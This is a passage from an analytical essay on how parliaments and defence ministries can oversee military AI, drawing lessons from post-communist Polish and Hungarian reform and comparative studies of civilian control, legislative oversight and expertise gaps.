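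The Polish and Hungarian defence committees were about equally short of staff, but the Polish one received far more detail on the budget and did the better job. This suggests that detailed information helps an understaffed committee a good deal, though two countries are too few to settle the matter.

The German drone vote is a reason for a larger correction, because members of parliament made the large orders conditional on a test without needing technical expertise. Legal power can therefore make up for some missing expertise, if it lets overseers withhold something the ministry wants until someone produces evidence.

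In one respect, military AI is easier for non-experts to oversee than post-communist defence reform was, because tests can show how often a program mistakes tractors for tanks. Hungary's parliament could withhold permission for a troop movement, but no test could have shown its members whether the army had the right structure.

The test has to be hard to manipulate, though. In 1990s Ukraine, a military inspectorate examined the readiness of the armed forces and reported to the president. Units were in such poor condition that an inspector could have failed almost any of them, and Betz suspects that the president used the findings against commanders who had displeased him. The navy commander had openly disagreed with concessions in talks with Russia about the Black Sea fleet. In October 1996 the inspectorate found his performance unsatisfactory and asked him to resign.

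All AI systems make some errors. Unless someone outside the project sets a pass mark before the trials, a minister could cite the same error rate to reject one supplier's program and accept another's.

### Eight defence ministries

Pion-Berlin, Acácio and Ivey (2019), in *Democratically consolidated, externally threatened, and NATO aligned*, looked for the same weakness in Israel, India, Taiwan, Spain and Poland, of which only Poland had been communist. They chose these countries because earlier theories predicted firm civilian control there. All five were democracies, and each faced a serious external threat or belonged to NATO. The study compares them with the United States, Britain and France, which scholars have long regarded as models.

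The researchers identified who held each leading post in the eight ministries, using official sources, press reports and professional profiles. They counted retired officers as military. They also asked country specialists by email how some of the ministries worked. Then they checked six indicators:

- The ministry stands in a single chain of command.
- The minister is a civilian.
- Civilians hold most of the leading posts.
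- The ministry does defence planning.
- Its civilians give the armed forces strategic guidance.
- Its civilians have enough education in defence.

The table leaves out posts that only an officer can hold, such as chief of staff.

| Country | Leading posts open to civilians | Posts civilians held | Civilian share | Indicators met, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 24 | 7 | 29.2% | 1 |
| India | 38 | 34 | 89.5% | 3 |
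| Taiwan | 17 | 5 | 29.4% | 2 |
| Spain | 18 | 9 | 50.0% | 3 |
| Poland | 28 | 19 | 67.9% | 1 |
| United States | 90 | 60 | 66.7% | 5 |
| Britain | 16 | 16 | 100% | 6 |
| France | 21 | 19 | 90.5% | 6 |

The study gives the average civilian share in the three model countries as 87%, although its own country figures average about 86%. Civilians held every open post in Britain but only two thirds in the United States, slightly less than in Poland and far less than in India. Civilians held 75% of all the posts in the three model countries combined, which is lower than the average of the country shares because most of the posts are in the Pentagon.

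Strategic guidance and education distinguish strong ministries from weak ones, but the share of posts held by civilians does not. All three models met the indicators for both guidance and education, and none of the other five met either. In India, civilians held 34 of 38 posts, but the examinations that select them test general ability, English and mathematics, and the armed forces write their own plans. Hungary's ministry had the same problem in the 1990s, when civilians held many posts but had little influence.

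Poland's low score depends partly on judgement. The study marks its leadership as not mostly civilian, although 67.9% were listed as civilians, because specialists believed that many of these were really military. It also finds two chains of command, although the 1997 constitution requires the president to act through the minister. The second chain seems to reflect rivalry between presidents and prime ministers more than the law. Several of the judgements about Poland rest on one specialist's emailed answers.

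Pion-Berlin and colleagues attribute the ministries' weakness to civilians knowing little about defence, which leads governments in a hurry to give ministry posts to officers. The officers gain experience and claim that only they can do the work, and civilians find it harder each year to take the posts back. Israel, India and Taiwan faced threats that left little time to train civilians. Spain and Poland had to prepare their forces for NATO, which put great emphasis on military readiness but asked only for "appropriate" civilian control.

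The United States, by contrast, invested early in civilian expertise when it faced the threat of nuclear weapons, and by the early 1960s its civilian strategists exercised real authority over the military. That precedent is encouraging for AI, since nuclear weapons were also new, secret and highly technical.

The study proposes its explanation as a subject for more research and cannot confirm it. Poor civilian education is both one of the six signs of a weak ministry and the proposed cause of the weakness, so the two will tend to appear together even if the explanation is wrong. The data on posts also come from a single point in time, although the explanation covers decades. The study reports that just over 60% of leading civilians in each model country worked on matters such as policy, planning or strategy, but gives no matching figure for the other five countries. Comparing those figures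 would have been more useful than comparing the share of posts.

Still, four of the five weak ministries are in countries that were never communist. Communist rule was therefore probably not the only cause of civilian ignorance in Warsaw and Budapest, which makes it more plausible that the same problem could arise with AI in London or Berlin.

### Whether legislators want to know

Pion-Berlin and colleagues left parliaments out. Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald (2023), in *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated*, compared legislatures in 15 democracies. They asked whether members could get information, were willing to oversee the military, and could use what they learned to influence it. Only the Bundestag matched the US Congress on all three. Most officers the researchers asked said they gave the legislature little or no thought when making decisions.

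The type of democracy explained little of the variation. *Overseen or Overlooked?* (Auerswald, Lagassé and Saideman, 2025), the book on the project, points to obstacles of capability and motivation. The two factors that mattered most were the number of committees working on defence and how closely they focused on it, and how tightly parties controlled their members. Canada and Britain have similar parliaments, but British backbenchers defy their leaders more often and oversee the armed forces more vigorously.

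Moore (2026), in *Book Notes*, reasonably complains that the book is mostly about types of legislature, which it finds hardly matter, and covers party discipline only briefly. Saideman, in *my books*, replies in effect that parties won't loosen their discipline just because scholars recommend it, whereas a parliament can easily create a second defence committee. That is practical advice, but a second committee may add little if its members obey the same leaders.

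Some legislators prefer not to have access to classified information. The Canadian politician Randall Garrison opposed security clearances for members of parliament because he could not have spoken publicly about what he learned, CJME reported. Lagassé and Saideman argue in *Public critic or secretive monitor* that such choices are driven by the search for votes, since an opposition party gains more from attacking the government in public than from quietly monitoring the armed forces.

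A legislature can usually decide to spend more on its own staff, which complicates the analogy with post-communist reform. A shortage of experts may mean that members don't want them. According to older figures in the R Street Institute's *War Powers*, funding for the four House committees that handle foreign and military affairs stayed roughly flat after 2001, while funding for the Defense and State departments rose by more than 60%.

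Better resources may not be enough either. Janse van Rensburg (2019) found that South Africa's parliament greatly improved its oversight structures and procedures between 2004 and 2014, but its oversight of the military did not improve to match. Briefings to a legislature may also miss the members who need them. Key members of Congress admitted they had no idea American troops were in Niger, according to War on the Rocks, although staff and at least some members had reportedly heard about the mission.

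Belgium found a way to interest political parties in classified information they can't make public. In October 2016, when Russia accused the Belgian air force of killing civilians in Syria, a committee with security clearances received enough information to show that the accusation was baseless, which satisfied the opposition. Lagassé and Saideman (2018), in *When civilian control is civil*, call this "community policing", a third kind of oversight alongside police patrols and fire alarms. Members get a lot of information for little effort because the two sides trust each other. New Zealand does something similar in public, with unclassified documents.

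This would suit a small parliament that can't afford many AI specialists, but it assumes that the ministry knows the truth. The Belgian air force knew where its aircraft had been, but a ministry that has accepted a supplier's accuracy figure without checking it could pass a wrong figure to a committee in good faith.

### When the generals do not know either

In the 1990s, the military expertise civilians lacked at least existed inside the state. The retired general who advised the Sejm's defence committee was hardly independent, but he understood how tank battalions were used. Hiring retired officers will not give a parliament the same help with neural networks.

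The remedies also change. A contract that lets the state test the model reduces the supplier's advantage over both civilians and officers, while replacing officers with civilians does not. Officers may support civilians in seeking the right to test, since their soldiers have to rely on the system in battle, but a commander who wants the system quickly may side with the supplier.

A supplier with an excellent commercial record may know little more than the ministry about how its program will perform in combat. Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI benefits from plentiful data, many chances to train and the rule of law, while war is rare, unpredictable and lawless. Ukraine's millions of battlefield images have weakened his point about data, though mainly for drones in that war. Realistic trials would teach both the supplier and the ministry more about how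 the program would cope with a different enemy.

### Reform without a prize

Poland and Hungary reformed partly because they wanted to join NATO. Ministers who improve oversight of military AI can expect no comparable reward, and the war in Ukraine mainly pushes them to adopt AI faster.

The lack of an incentive like NATO membership may matter less than it seems. NATO's demands encouraged governments to change their laws and train their officers, but Pion-Berlin and colleagues found no penalty for neglecting civilian control. Betz writes that for most of the 1990s Poland and Hungary treated membership as an end in itself. The prospect of membership worked best at producing formal control, which most parliaments facing military AI already have.

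Some countries reformed without the prospect of joining NATO. After military rule, Argentina turned a ministry run by officers into one run by civilians, with routines that still let officers contribute, according to *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control*. Belgium changed its procedures after scandals, and New Zealand after a crisis between politicians and the military. Each reform followed a failure that everyone could see. Governments that wait for a similar shock before they reform AI oversight may wait a long time, because outsiders can seldom tell when software has caused a mistake.

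### Approval that goes out of date

The law that put Poland's general staff under the minister did not need renewing every month. A model's approval may. Suppose each monthly update has a one-in-twenty chance of introducing a serious fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one update has done so within a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

If a model is updated during the year, a test from January would be weak evidence about the version in service in December. Frequent changes of minister and adviser did damage in the 1990s even when the subject changed slowly, and they would do more with military AI, which changes faster. An inquiry every few years may be enough to examine how a ministry is organised, but overseeing a model requires someone to follow it from version to version.

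In *Improving Parliamentary Scrutiny of Defence*, Lagassé (2022) proposes that at the start of a Canadian troop deployment, the minister give members of parliament a memorandum on the mission's legal basis, aims, timetable and rough cost. Members could later measure the mission against the memorandum, and an extension would require a new one. Parliaments could adapt this for military AI by requiring a memorandum on what a system is for, where it may operate and how it performed in trials, with a new memorandum for each significant update.

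Lagassé also explains why a government might agree. Opposition criticism thrives when members are uninformed, because they can then accuse the government of anything.

### Specialists who work elsewhere

Hungary had hardly any civilians who had studied defence. Plenty of people understand machine learning, but many work for companies that pay far more than a ministry does. Ministries in Warsaw and London have also paid less than private employers.

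Funding would help, and a parliament needs only a few specialists. Five specialists at €250,000 each would cost €1.25 million a year, less than half a per cent of Germany's initial contract for the HX-2. Parliament would also need rules on which jobs they can take afterwards, because a specialist who hopes to work for a supplier has a reason to judge it leniently.

A country can have many defence specialists and still have few in its ministry. Israel has a large and well-informed community of civilian defence experts. Yet Pion-Berlin and colleagues found that only five of the 39 senior directors and researchers at one Tel Aviv institute had ever had any association with the defence ministry, and all five were former high-ranking officers. In Taiwan, the civil service blocked attempts to bring in better-trained civilians from outside. A ministry that raises its salaries but keeps recruitment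 rules meant for general administrators could similarly fail to bring in AI engineers.

### Democracies that live with the gap

The strongest objection is that stable democracies have managed for decades with poorly informed civilians. India and Israel have been democracies for about seventy years, and their armies obey elected governments. If officers can plan wars without much civilian guidance, perhaps they can choose software too, and the money for parliamentary AI experts would be better spent elsewhere.

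The objection is right about the survival of democracy, since a committee's inability to read a test report is not a reason to expect a coup. Betz similarly thought the main problem in the countries he studied was competent public administration, not preventing coups. He wanted researchers to judge a defence ministry much as they would any other public body, by how well it is managed and whether it gives good value for money.

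By that standard, uninformed control does harm, though the harm is hard to see from outside. In India, according to *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control*, it has reduced military effectiveness and made it harder for the services to work together. Pion-Berlin and colleagues also describe an Indian doctrine that lets regional commanders near the border with Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons, decide when to escalate and how far.

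Years without a disaster are weak evidence that a risk of that kind is low. If the annual risk is constant, 25 years without a disaster show, with 95% confidence, only that it is below about 11%.

The best reply, however, is that the older democracies got by with ignorant civilians partly because their officers were competent, and they can't count on that with AI. When an Indian minister leaves planning to the generals, it is done by people who have studied war for decades and who serve the state. But the army may have no figures of its own on an AI system's error rate, so a minister who leaves theubject to the army may in practice be leaving it to the supplier.

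They also cannot count on noticing the harm. Software's part in the Minab school strike is hard to establish even though the strike was widely reported, so the absence of known AI disasters is poor evidence that oversight is good enough.

This reply is much weaker for software whose errors users would notice without an inspector. If a payroll program fails, soldiers will find out on payday, and parliament can safely wait for their complaints.
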